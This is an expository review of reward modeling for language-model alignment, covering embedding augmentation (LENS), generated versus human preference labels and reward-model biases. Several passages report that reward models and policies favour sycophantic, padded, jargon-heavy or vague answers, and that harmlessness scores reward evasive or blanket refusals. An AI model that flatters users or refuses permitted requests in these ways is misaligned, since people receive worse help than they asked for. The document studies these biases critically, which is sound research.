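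The method's formula pairs any preferred embedding, original or copied, with any rejected one, even one from a different prompt. Suppose people would rate two answers about tax 9 and 8 out of 10, and two answers about grief 3 and 2. Pairing answers across the prompts gives one correct comparison, 9 over 2, and one wrong one, 3 over 8. Since each prompt supplies one preferred and one rejected answer, these mistakes should act more like noise than a bias towards tax. The formula would also turn 1,000 comparisons, with one copy of each answer, into 4 million pairs. The largest training sets had about 8,000, so Tao and colleagues must have used only some of the possible pairs, perhaps only those that shared a prompt.

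A reward model can still work when its training compares answers to different prompts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) trained reward models for answers about images by comparing every preferred answer in a batch of eight with all eight rejected ones. The largest model matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks.

### How far can a copy move?

Tao and colleagues prove that a copied comparison keeps its order if the original answers were far enough apart. Let r* be the best scoring network of the chosen kind that could be fitted to the original preferences, and let ê⁺ and ê⁻ be the copies. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

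r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − 2L_r(L_g t + ε)^α.

Here L_r and α limit how sharply the score can change as an embedding moves, L_g limits how much the decoder stretches distances, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. The length of the noise is at most

t = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ)),

where σ is the noise's standard deviation and d is the number of latent dimensions. With σ = 0.1 and d = 16, the leading part, σ√d, is 0.4. For 95% confidence, t is 0.64.

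The reconstruction error is probably the bigger problem. Tao and colleagues give its average square as 0.83, so a typical rebuilt embedding is about 0.91 from the original even with no noise, and the theorem needs the worst case, which can't be smaller than that. They don't give L_r, L_g or α. If all three were 1, the deduction would be at least 2 × (0.64 + 0.91), or 3.1. Two answers 4 points apart would keep a gap of at least 0.9, but a comparison that splits people 60 to 40 has a gap of only 0.41 and would have no protection. Smaller constants would protect more comparisons. Whatever their values, the deduction is the same for every comparison, so close and contested ones lose protection first. (An appendix treats 0.01 as the standard deviation instead of the variance. That would reduce t to 0.06 but leave the reconstruction error unchanged.)

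This is a worst-case bound, and the copies did better in practice. Tao and colleagues used a network trained on 100,000 comparisons as a stand-in for r*. Measured this way, the average gap fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the orderings stayed the same. At that rate, about 430 of the 7,000 copies in an eightfold set would have the wrong order according to the stand-in.

However, the standard here is r*, which can rank the two answers differently from the person who labelled them. When it does, the original gap r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) is negative, and the theorem guarantees nothing useful about the copy. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a linear reward model picked the human-preferred answer in 66% of test comparisons from HH-RLHF. If r* did about as well, the theorem would guarantee nothing useful for roughly a third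 of the human labels.

### Are the copies new evidence?

Theorem 2 concerns the reward model trained on the copies. Its estimation error is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of r*. The theorem states that enough copies will reduce this error, provided that the VAE's reconstruction error shrinks in proportion to N^(−p) as the number of original comparisons, N, grows, and that N is above a threshold. The proof compares two upper bounds:

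- originals only: C√(D/N)
- originals and copies: C√(D/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) B N^(−p).

Here k is the factor by which copying enlarges the dataset, D is about 4,099 and mostly reflects the length of the embeddings, and C and B are constants estimated from experiments. The first part of the second bound shrinks as k grows, because Tao and colleagues count the copies as if they were kN independent comparisons. The last part is the penalty for training on distorted embeddings.

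Copies of one comparison are not independent. If the annotator misread the question, all of them have the same mistake. A standard correction for related observations puts the effective number at

kN / (1 + (k − 1)c),

where c is the correlation between observations from the same source. For errors in the label, c is 1 and the formula gives back N, however many copies there are. Even with c = 0.9, 8,000 pairs made from 1,000 comparisons would be worth only about 1,100 independent ones.

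The proof also reverses an inequality. As k grows, the ratio of the second bound to the first approaches (B/(C√D)) × N^(1/2 − p), and the bound with copies is smaller only if this limit is below 1. Tao and colleagues estimate p at 0.26, which makes the exponent positive, so the condition holds when N is small. Their other estimates, C = 0.24 and B = 5.63, put the threshold at about 66 original comparisons. They conclude that copying helps above this threshold, but their own estimates make the bound with copies smaller only below it. This makes sense because the error from having few labels shrinks faster than the VAE's error, so distortion in the copies matters relatively more as the number of originals grows. In any case, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

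Tao and colleagues fitted these constants to reward-model losses on 10,000 held-out human comparisons from HH-RLHF, so the constants contain some information about human judgments. At N = 1,000, the fitted curves give an excess loss of 0.49 for the originals alone and 0.81 after doubling the data with copies. These values are reconstructed from the fit because the paper doesn't list the losses. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct choices, since an overconfident reward model can rank just as many pairs correctly and still have a larger loss on the pairs it gets wrong. Even so, these results are the paper's most direct evidence about held-out human judgments, and they weigh against adding the copies.

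### What improved in the experiments?

The main experiments support the opposite conclusion. Tao and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, separately, 1,000 from TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They enlarged each set, trained a reward model on it, and used that model for best-of-n sampling with 16 answers per prompt. Skywork, a gold reward model, then scored the chosen answers.

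| Source of the extra comparisons | HH-RLHF, originals only | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, originals only | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, fully fine-tuned reward model | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sampling from a plain Gaussian | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The new-text method scored lower than LENS, even though a reward model trained on more than 100,000 comparisons labelled its new answers, giving it indirect access to far more data. LENS also generated its data in 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the new-text method.

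Plain Gaussian sampling skips the VAE and draws new embeddings from a normal distribution fitted to the old ones. The reward model got worse as it trained on more of these samples, so more data doesn't always help. LENS's score also depended on the noise variance. At fourfold augmentation, it scored 1.96 with a variance of 0.01, but 1.63 with 0.001 and 1.51 with 1.0. Copies helped at every dataset size from 100 to 50,000 originals, raising the score from 0.68 to 0.93 at 100. Theorem 2 can't explain this pattern, because its corrected bound favours copies only for very small datasets.

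The meaning of the scores depends on where Skywork's training preferences came from, and most did not come from people. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the model's 81,973 training pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73% of them and GPT-4 labelled 10%. The other 17% are listed as human, but almost half of these come from a safety dataset with labels for whether a prompt was harmful and whether the answer refused. The developers used a fixed rule to rank these answers, placing refusals higher for harmful prompts and lower for harmless ones, rather than having a person choose between two answers. That leaves 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total, based on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were.

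There are two Skywork models, one built on Gemma-2-27B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also supplied the embeddings for LENS. If Tao and colleagues used the Llama version, the reward model and its judge had the same starting model, which is one form of the general problem with gold reward models. The result still has some value, because the LENS reward model never trained on Skywork's scores. There is no obvious reason for its scores to agree more with Skywork's after copying unless it had become better at detecting something that Skywork also rewards. That could be general quality or a style that both models happen to score highly.

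The scores can also make a small improvement look large. In one example, a Reddit user asked whether a limit on how many people can share a bedroom was a law or only a guideline. The reward model trained on copies chose a rambling summary that ended with the stray words "Stuff to do." The model trained on the originals chose a different muddled summary. Skywork scored them −0.8 and −2.3, a difference about twice the average gain on TL;DR, although both summaries are poor.

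In another experiment, Tao and colleagues used reward models to pick training answers for a language model. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on a LENS reward model's picks over the one trained on picks from a reward model that had learned from generated text, by 61% to 39%. This shows that the benefit isn't limited to Skywork's scores. But GPT-4 is also a model, and the main results don't include a test against held-out human choices.

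### What can a copy add?

A simplified case shows how copies could help without containing anything new about people. Suppose the reward is linear, r(e) = w·e, and we add independent noise of variance s² to every number in both embeddings. If z is the original score gap, the average loss rises by approximately

s² ‖w‖² × sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)).

This is a penalty on large weights. It discourages the reward model from relying heavily on small details of the embeddings, which is useful when there are only 1,000 labels and 4,096 numbers for each answer. The penalty per comparison is greatest when the two answers are nearly tied. The formula contains no new human judgment, and statisticians often add similar penalties without generating any data.

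LENS is more selective because the decoder determines which changes are possible. The VAE has to compress each embedding into 16 numbers, and the term that separates the two groups favors keeping whatever usually distinguishes preferred from rejected answers. If most of the original labels favor clear explanations, a copy will probably preserve clarity. But if tact decided only five comparisons, the VAE may leave it out of the 16 numbers, and the copies will blur the difference in tact between those answers. So the copies can strengthen what most of the labels have in common and weaken a value that rarely decides a comparison.

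Noisy copies of the labeled comparisons can't supply a value that is missing altogether. Each copy is a function of the original comparisons, a frozen language model and random noise, so the data processing inequality also applies here. The noise can even train the reward model to ignore a quality that people care about. If it makes some copies slightly more condescending and others slightly less, every copy still keeps its original label, so the reward model is trained on examples where condescension varies without changing which response is preferred. A person shown the same change might have reversed the label.

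LENS also assumes that answers with similar embeddings deserve the same verdict. This is often reasonable, as when two answers differ only in word order, but it is risky when a small change matters a great deal to people, such as adding "not" to medical advice. How far such a change moves the embedding depends on the language model, so LENS still relies on a model's measure of similarity even though people gave all the labels.

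Copying also multiplies errors in the original labels. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, expanding the dataset eightfold gives 800 wrong labels out of 8,000. The proportion is the same, but the bigger dataset can give false confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 comparisons about some topic favour the blunter answer. The 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so people might be evenly split or close to it. Counting 800 copies as separate judgments would reduce the margin to about 3 points and make a preference for bluntness look well established. Systematic errors are worse. With HH-RLHF, for example, the copies would also repeat the crowdworkers' habit of rewarding evasive answers to harmful prompts.

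### Changes whose meaning people know

Some newer methods alter the answers in ways that people can interpret. Li and colleagues edit captions, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one, and mark the original caption as better. No person compares the two, but the researchers know why the edited one is worse. The choice of edits largely determines what the reward model rewards. Two of their reward models, trained on different subsets of the edits, had similar scores on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed in their accuracy at judging hallucinations in another (72.0% and 78.4%). With LENS, nobody chooses what a small change to the 16 numbers means, and it would be hard to find out.

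Research on generated images uses similar methods. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) makes 100 altered versions of the preferred image in each human comparison, with visible changes such as blur, distortion and JPEG compression. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) adds noise to internal representations, as LENS does, but adjusts the certainty of the comparison to the amount of noise. That adjustment seems sensible for LENS too, particularly for close comparisons, where a small change is most likely to make the human label wrong.

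Another approach keeps real answers and multiplies only the labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, train a linear probe on the embeddings from 500 human comparisons and use it to label up to 50,000 pairs of real answers. These pairs include variety that the 500 comparisons lacked, but the probe can judge them only by what it learned from those 500.

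On HH-RLHF the probe agreed with the human labels 57–62% of the time, which is probably further below the ceiling than Galatolo and Beloucif suggest. They set the ceiling at the annotators' 63% agreement with each other, but the linear reward model reached 66%. If each annotator independently gives the majority's answer with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 63% then implies q ≈ 0.75, so a model that always predicted the majority would match individual labels about 75% of the time.

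They also measured how many original labels it takes to outperform the probe. According to a language model judge, policies trained with DPO on up to 50,000 probe labels beat those trained on 1,000 original labels for four of five models, but lost to those trained on 2,500 for all five. In a smaller check, four people judged 250 pairs of responses, and their results pointed in the same direction. The probe therefore made 500 labels as useful as perhaps two to five times as many in this setting, which is a real saving but far less than a hundredfold increase in human evidence.

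Their results also raise a concern about using embeddings from an instruction-tuned model, as LENS does in its main experiments. In PRISM, where annotators come from many countries, the average embeddings of preferred and rejected answers were clearly separate in a pretrained model. After instruction and preference training, the difference was much smaller or gone. Decoding more embeddings won't restore the distinction between what a group prefers and what it rejects if the embeddings have already lost it.

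Developers who can still collect labels may gain more from choosing comparisons carefully than from copying existing labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model as labels arrive and use its uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Each new judgment could correct the reward model where it was wrong, whereas a copied label can only repeat an earlier answer.

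## How do generated labels compare with human ones?

The cleanest way to compare generated and human labels would be to have a model and people label the same prompts and answers, train a reward model on each set of labels, and ask people to judge the resulting policies. In many studies, however, the answers differ as well as the labels, or a language model judges the outcome.

### Relabelling the same answers

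Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came close to this design. They used public datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. They then had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label the same pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, because language models often favour an answer for its position. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each model to train a policy, and had human raters judge the policies' answers.

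| Result | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from human labels, accuracy on held-out human choices | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward model from generated labels, same test | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy from human labels, preferred to the untrained policy | 73% | 64% | – |
| Policy from generated labels, preferred to the untrained policy | 71% | 63% | – |
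| Policy from generated labels, preferred to the one from human labels | 50% | 52% | – |
| Answers rated harmless (human labels / generated labels) | – | – | 76% / 88% |

The reward models trained on generated labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting people's choices on all three tasks, but people liked the policies trained with either kind about equally. Lee and colleagues point out that the human-trained reward models had an advantage in the accuracy test, because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. If the annotators who supplied those labels had an unusual taste for short summaries, for example, only the human-trained model could have learned it.

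Labels of different quality can still produce similarly popular policies. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of cases it picked the same position after the order of the summaries was reversed. People still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the untrained one 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% for the large labeller. In one experiment, labels from a more detailed prompt produced a better policy than labels from a simple prompt, even though their reward model was less accurate (74.2% compared with 77.9%).

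Length explains part of the improvement from both kinds of label. Summaries from the trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, up from 132 before training. After a rough statistical correction for length, the win rates over the untrained policy fell to 61% for human labels and 59% for generated ones, so more than half of the apparent advantage was associated with the extra length.

The harmlessness result favours generated labels, but raters only marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. The human labels also came from HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. We can conclude that training on generated labels made the policy avoid harm more reliably, but not that people would rather use it.

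PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78% of the summary pairs, which Lee and colleagues compare favourably with the 73–77% agreement among people on that dataset. But they tested the model only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, and people would probably agree with each other more often on those pairs too.

### When a model judges the outcome

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a labeller with only 125 million parameters on human labels for part of HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. They then trained policies on either its labels or the original human ones. The labeller agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, yet a gold reward model scored the policies trained on its labels as high as those trained on human labels, or higher. GPT-4 rated the two about equal.

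Tao and Li's explanation is that the human labels were often poor. In one case, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The small model chose the answer suggesting kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the annotator had chosen the reply "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" The gold reward model scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3% of all cases where the small model and the human label disagreed.

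Another of their results suggests that the outcome measure was not sensitive enough to label quality. They trained a policy only on the pairs where the small model had contradicted the annotator, so every label was the reverse of the human one. Its gold reward still rose by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for the full set, even though the gold reward model itself preferred the annotators' choices in those pairs on average. This is probably because the procedure first trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers, and imitating even the worse of two assistant replies will improve a raw pretrained model. Since training on reversed labels still produced about two-thirds of the gain, similar scores are weak evidence that two sets of labels are equally good.

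*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers from the effect of training on its labels. Developers often fine-tuned a model on answers by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on comparisons labelled by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points, but fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better. When GPT-4 had also written the answers for the first step, its labels added very little. GPT-4 also judged the final results, using the same instructions as for labelling, which should have favoured the models trained on its labels.

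Sharma and colleagues did not test human labels, so their results don't show which kind is better. They do show that the gains from generated labels can come from making up for weak example answers. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the student model's answers were typically around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Even perfectly accurate labels comparing the student's answers couldn't close this gap. Imitating the teacher worked better, because the student rarely produced anything good enough to reinforce. The same limit would apply to human labels.

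### How the question is asked

How often a model agrees with people also depends on whether it compares answers or scores them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested both ways of getting labels from Llama-3.1-405B on the tasks Lee and colleagues had used. When the model picked the better of two answers, it agreed with people on 73% of summaries, 68% of helpfulness pairs and 60% of harmlessness pairs. When it scored each answer and the higher score won, agreement rose to 79%, 74% and 82%. The 60% figure alone could make the model seem unfit to label harm.

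Asking for a direct comparison sometimes works better than scoring each answer separately. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested language models and reward models against scientists' ratings of hypotheses written by AI. The language models did better when asked directly which hypothesis was better, because separate scores could tie. The format affects human labels too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and direct rankings of the same two answers disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. The agreement rate between generated and human labels therefore depends on how both the model and the people were asked.

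### Human and generated datasets

A larger comparison comes from the company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of the most popular public preference datasets, using the same method each time. They tested the models on seven benchmarks, including one made up of about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The table includes HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes as covering diverse tasks and languages.

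| Training data | Who labelled it | Accuracy on Arena votes | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | Users of the site | 69.4% | 61.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Human annotators | 65.5% | 68.2% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Crowdworkers | 41.9% | 44.8% |

Users' votes were the best training data for predicting other users' votes, but GPT-4's labels gave a better average across the benchmarks. That average is not a neutral measure of human judgment, because several of the other benchmarks test correctness or use labels that models helped to make. The datasets also differ in size and in the answers they contain, so the differences in results cannot be attributed to the labels alone. Still, the reward model in the last row was trained on human labels and did worse than chance at predicting other people's votes.

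Combining all the datasets gave an average of 68.9%, slightly below the best single dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to correct existing labels on a large scale. They gathered 40 million public comparisons into a collection called SynPref-40M and kept 26 million. Models had written at least part of the text in more than 99% of the collection.

### How SynPref-40M combines people and models

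The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, in eight rounds. Language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities a good answer should have. The models also wrote a guideline for judging each pair. Human annotators checked and edited this material before choosing the better answer. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could consult other models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the resulting labels "gold".

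Language models supplied a larger set of "silver" labels. A reward model trained on the silver labels and took a test on the gold ones, which showed where it was weak. For each gold pair, the system then looked for similar unchecked pairs. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer, the number of pairs to fetch was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.

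A mistake brought in eight similar pairs, a correct choice with 60% confidence brought in four, and a correct choice with 90% confidence brought in one. Before labelling each new pair, the language models received up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each model could answer several times, and the system combined each model's answers before combining the results across models.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model only on gold labels. The main filter kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. An experimental version of the final reward model also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

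People made less than 0.5% of the final labels for the 26 million pairs. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

### What the human work added

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part added to the average benchmark score in the first round. Having language models filter the new data without human guidance added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 over plain model labelling, so some of the benefit of human judgment carried over to pairs that nobody had checked.

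In a second experiment, they varied how the annotators worked, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the model-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of annotations covered a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before annotation already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels may therefore not be a real improvement. People who read two answers and picked one added about as little as unaided language models did. The large gain came when people had guidelines and could check claims.

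The 2.3 points are hard to credit to people alone, because the annotators used search engines, model-written guidelines and some of the strongest language models available. A model with the same tools might have provided part of the gain. Liu and colleagues ran a longer experiment without human guidance, in which language models and a reward model filtered the data. After eight rounds, this version scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the human-guided version and 72.2 for uncurated data. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs raised the human-guided score to 83.0, but the other only to 74.5. Filtering without human guidance apparently didn't identify wrong labels accurately enough for reversing them to help much.

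The advantage may have shrunk since then. Liu and colleagues could not afford to label on this scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, and newer models are much more capable.

### Predicting real users' votes

The 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on the 26 million pairs picked the answer that users had voted for in 77.3% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did so in 67.7%. The size of this lead depends heavily on the starting model, as the same data gave 76.9% with Gemma 2 9B but only 70.6% with Qwen3-8B. When Liu and colleagues combined all of their labelling models into one judge, it reached 75.7%, which is better than GPT-4o and 1.6 points below the Llama-based reward model.

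They also checked whether the test had leaked into the training data. They first removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. Later they searched the prompts and both answers for runs as short as five, and a language model reviewed the matches and found no genuine overlap. This search for copied text is fairly thorough, but it could miss a paraphrased question. The reward model could also have learned the tastes of Arena's users without seeing any of the test questions, if the training data included votes from the public Arena collections.

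The Llama version had a smaller lead in a second human test, which used a set of human preferences that the company had held back. It agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

### Which judgments can a model make?

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold pairs by several methods and counted how often each method matched the gold label. They separated objective pairs, such as those that depend on a fact or working code, from subjective ones, where the label was potentially controversial.

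| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

In the first two rows, models alone were 6 points behind people on objective pairs and 13 points behind on subjective ones. These rows are more informative than the bottom one, where guided models had two advantages that neither of the other methods had. Annotators had made the gold labels with help from language models, which favours methods that also combine people and models. The examples given to the guided models also came from the same gold set as the test pairs, so a model could sometimes match the label by following a similar case. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that guided models have better judgment than people.

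Other results also suggest that models are strongest where an answer can be checked. The combined judge trailed the 8-billion-parameter reward model on users' votes but beat it by 89.6% to 83.4% on a benchmark with verifiable answers. Liu and colleagues report that language models were more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding, since few annotators were experts in every subject.

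Generated labels have a mixed record on harm. They did well in Lee and colleagues' harmlessness test, but Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people much less when it had to choose between two answers than when it scored them separately. Choosing may be harder partly because the answers often differ little in harmfulness. Lee and colleagues stopped asking their raters to rank answers for harmlessness because many were equally safe. Generated labels seem dependable for recognising clear harm, but less so for deciding which of two borderline answers is worse.

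Tao and Li's small labeller also disagreed with people most on close calls. They asked GPT-4 to judge each of the same pairs ten times. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 84% of the time when the small labeller and the annotator had agreed, but only 66% of the time when they had disagreed. For two replies about wearing a life jacket while snorkelling, it chose each one five times, though a single generated label would have recorded one of them as better.

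Developers can respond by routing some comparisons to people and the rest to models. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures, and human feedback for values and subtle context. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes that Constitutional AI instead divided the work by topic, leaving harmlessness to a model and helpfulness to people. That is defensible for obvious harms, but harmlessness also includes disputed cases. Routing comparisons by how contested they are would better separate the disputed cases from the obvious ones.

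On the figures above, replacing plain model labels with human ones gains about 6 matches per 100 objective pairs and 13 per 100 subjective pairs, so an hour of human work gains roughly twice as many matches on the subjective ones. Liu and colleagues instead prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator couldn't decide, because training on opposing preferences in early experiments had led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format.

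Filtering by agreement can have a similar effect. *RightDiff* (2026) used a large Qwen model to analyse comparisons and discarded any analysis whose verdict contradicted the existing label. Some of those labels came from the earlier Skywork dataset, where models had supplied most of the labels, so people may have agreed with some of the discarded verdicts. In both projects, the reward model learns mainly from comparisons with a clear winner and gets little evidence about questions on which people disagree. On those questions, a developer could learn very little from a high score about what people value.

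## When do the generator's tastes become the reward model's?

When a labeller's mistakes favour some feature of the answers, the learned reward moves away from human judgment and towards the tendencies of the models that made the data. A labeller whose mistakes don't favour any feature can therefore produce a good reward model, even if it makes more mistakes than a labeller whose reward model prefers the wrong answers.

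### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that people prefer a concise answer to a longer one 60% of the time. The reward gap that fits this best is 0.41. Now let a labeller flip 20% of the labels at random. The concise answer still wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.24. The reward model is less confident but ranks the answers the same way. In general, if people prefer an answer with probability p and the labeller flips a share η of the labels, the answer wins with probability

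1/2 + (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2),

which stays on the same side of 50% as long as η is below one half. Noise does cost data. It takes about 2.8 times as many labels to distinguish 56% from an even split as it does to distinguish 60%.

Now suppose the labeller favours longer answers and picks the concise one only 35% of the time. The best-fitting gap is −0.62, so the reward model scores the longer answer higher. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise without correcting it: the margin of error around 35% is about 9 points with 100 labels and about 1 point with 10,000. The labeller's bias may have changed as few as a quarter of the labels, whereas flipping 40% at random would still have left the concise answer ahead, with 52%.

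Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate random errors well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels random scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. It scored 72% with three quarters of the labels random and 53%, close to chance, with all of them random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping a moderate share of labels hardly affected accuracy and mainly changed the model's confidence, as we would expect from the shrinking gap. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance followed the same trend as the data grew even when noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although the trend may need more data to emerge clearly.

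We can infer little from these results about a model labeller with consistent tastes. Random, symmetric flips are the standard assumption in research on noisy labels, and *ROPO* (2024) adopts it for preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that human errors can be systematic too, because annotators who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction.

A judge's systematic errors matter only when they follow something the reward model can detect in the answer itself. Some judges, for example, prefer whichever answer comes first. If developers randomise the order, this preference acts like random noise, because the reward model scores each answer separately, without information about the order.

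### Features that travel with quality

Drift can occur even when every label is right, because a label doesn't record why one answer is better. Suppose a reward model has the form

r = a × quality + b × length,

and in every training pair the better answer is one unit better and also one unit longer. The gap is always a + b. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore fit the labels equally well, and no amount of similar data can separate them. They come apart when a policy pads an answer without improving it. Padding earns nothing under (2, 0), but under (0, 2) it is the only thing that earns anything.

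Real data is less extreme, but the problem remains. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data leaves the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size, so an irrelevant feature can look the same as a relevant one. This lets the model that writes the answers influence the reward as well. If its more careful answers also tend to have more bullet points, people who care only about the content will still produce labels that favour bullet points.

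*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found lists in 39% of the answers that Chatbot Arena users preferred and 32% of those they rejected. Users may like lists, or the models that write lists may also write better answers, and counting features in a dataset can't show which explanation is right.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations with counterfactual pairs, meaning two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them.

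They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three human judgments on each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. The table shows how often the human majority chose the version with more of the feature, and how often the reward models did on average.

| Feature strengthened | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Structure | 90% | about the same |
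| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people | about 50% |
| Vagueness | 61% | much lower |

The result for length resembles the invented labeller above, since people tended to prefer the concise answer while the reward models tended to prefer the longer one. But a strong preference isn't necessarily a bias. The models strongly preferred structured answers, and people liked them just as much.

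Reward models and people can also choose a feature at similar overall rates but disagree about individual answers. The reward models chose the sycophantic version nearly as often as people did but disagreed with them on 41% of the pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs. They would have disagreed on about 48% if they had chosen independently at the rates in the table, so the reward models' choices about jargon were essentially no help in predicting people's. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

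Some of this disagreement comes from the human annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average about 75%. The annotators scored 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy, so the majority label for a single pair means little for those two features. The score for vagueness was a more convincing 86%, but three of the paper's authors supplied those labels.

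To look for the source of the biases, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Models supplied most of the labels in the original Skywork collection, although the researchers describe these preferences as human, so the reward models probably learned to favor jargon partly from other models.

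A simple imbalance in the training labels can't explain why the reward models score long or vague answers highly, because the correlation of length and vagueness with those labels was close to their correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. The cause may be a combination of features, or the starting model.

### Training a taste away

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature reduced disagreement with people by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no change on RewardBench. The change for length was 3 points, and disagreement rose by about 4 points each for structure and sycophancy. The confidence intervals for these last three changes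 include zero.

The repair also follows a fixed recipe, which marks the feature as worse every time. That works for vagueness, but people often prefer structure, so training against structure can overcorrect. The new pairs also add the feature to an answer that was already worse. A cleaner comparison would show people the rejected answer with and without the feature and ask which they prefer.

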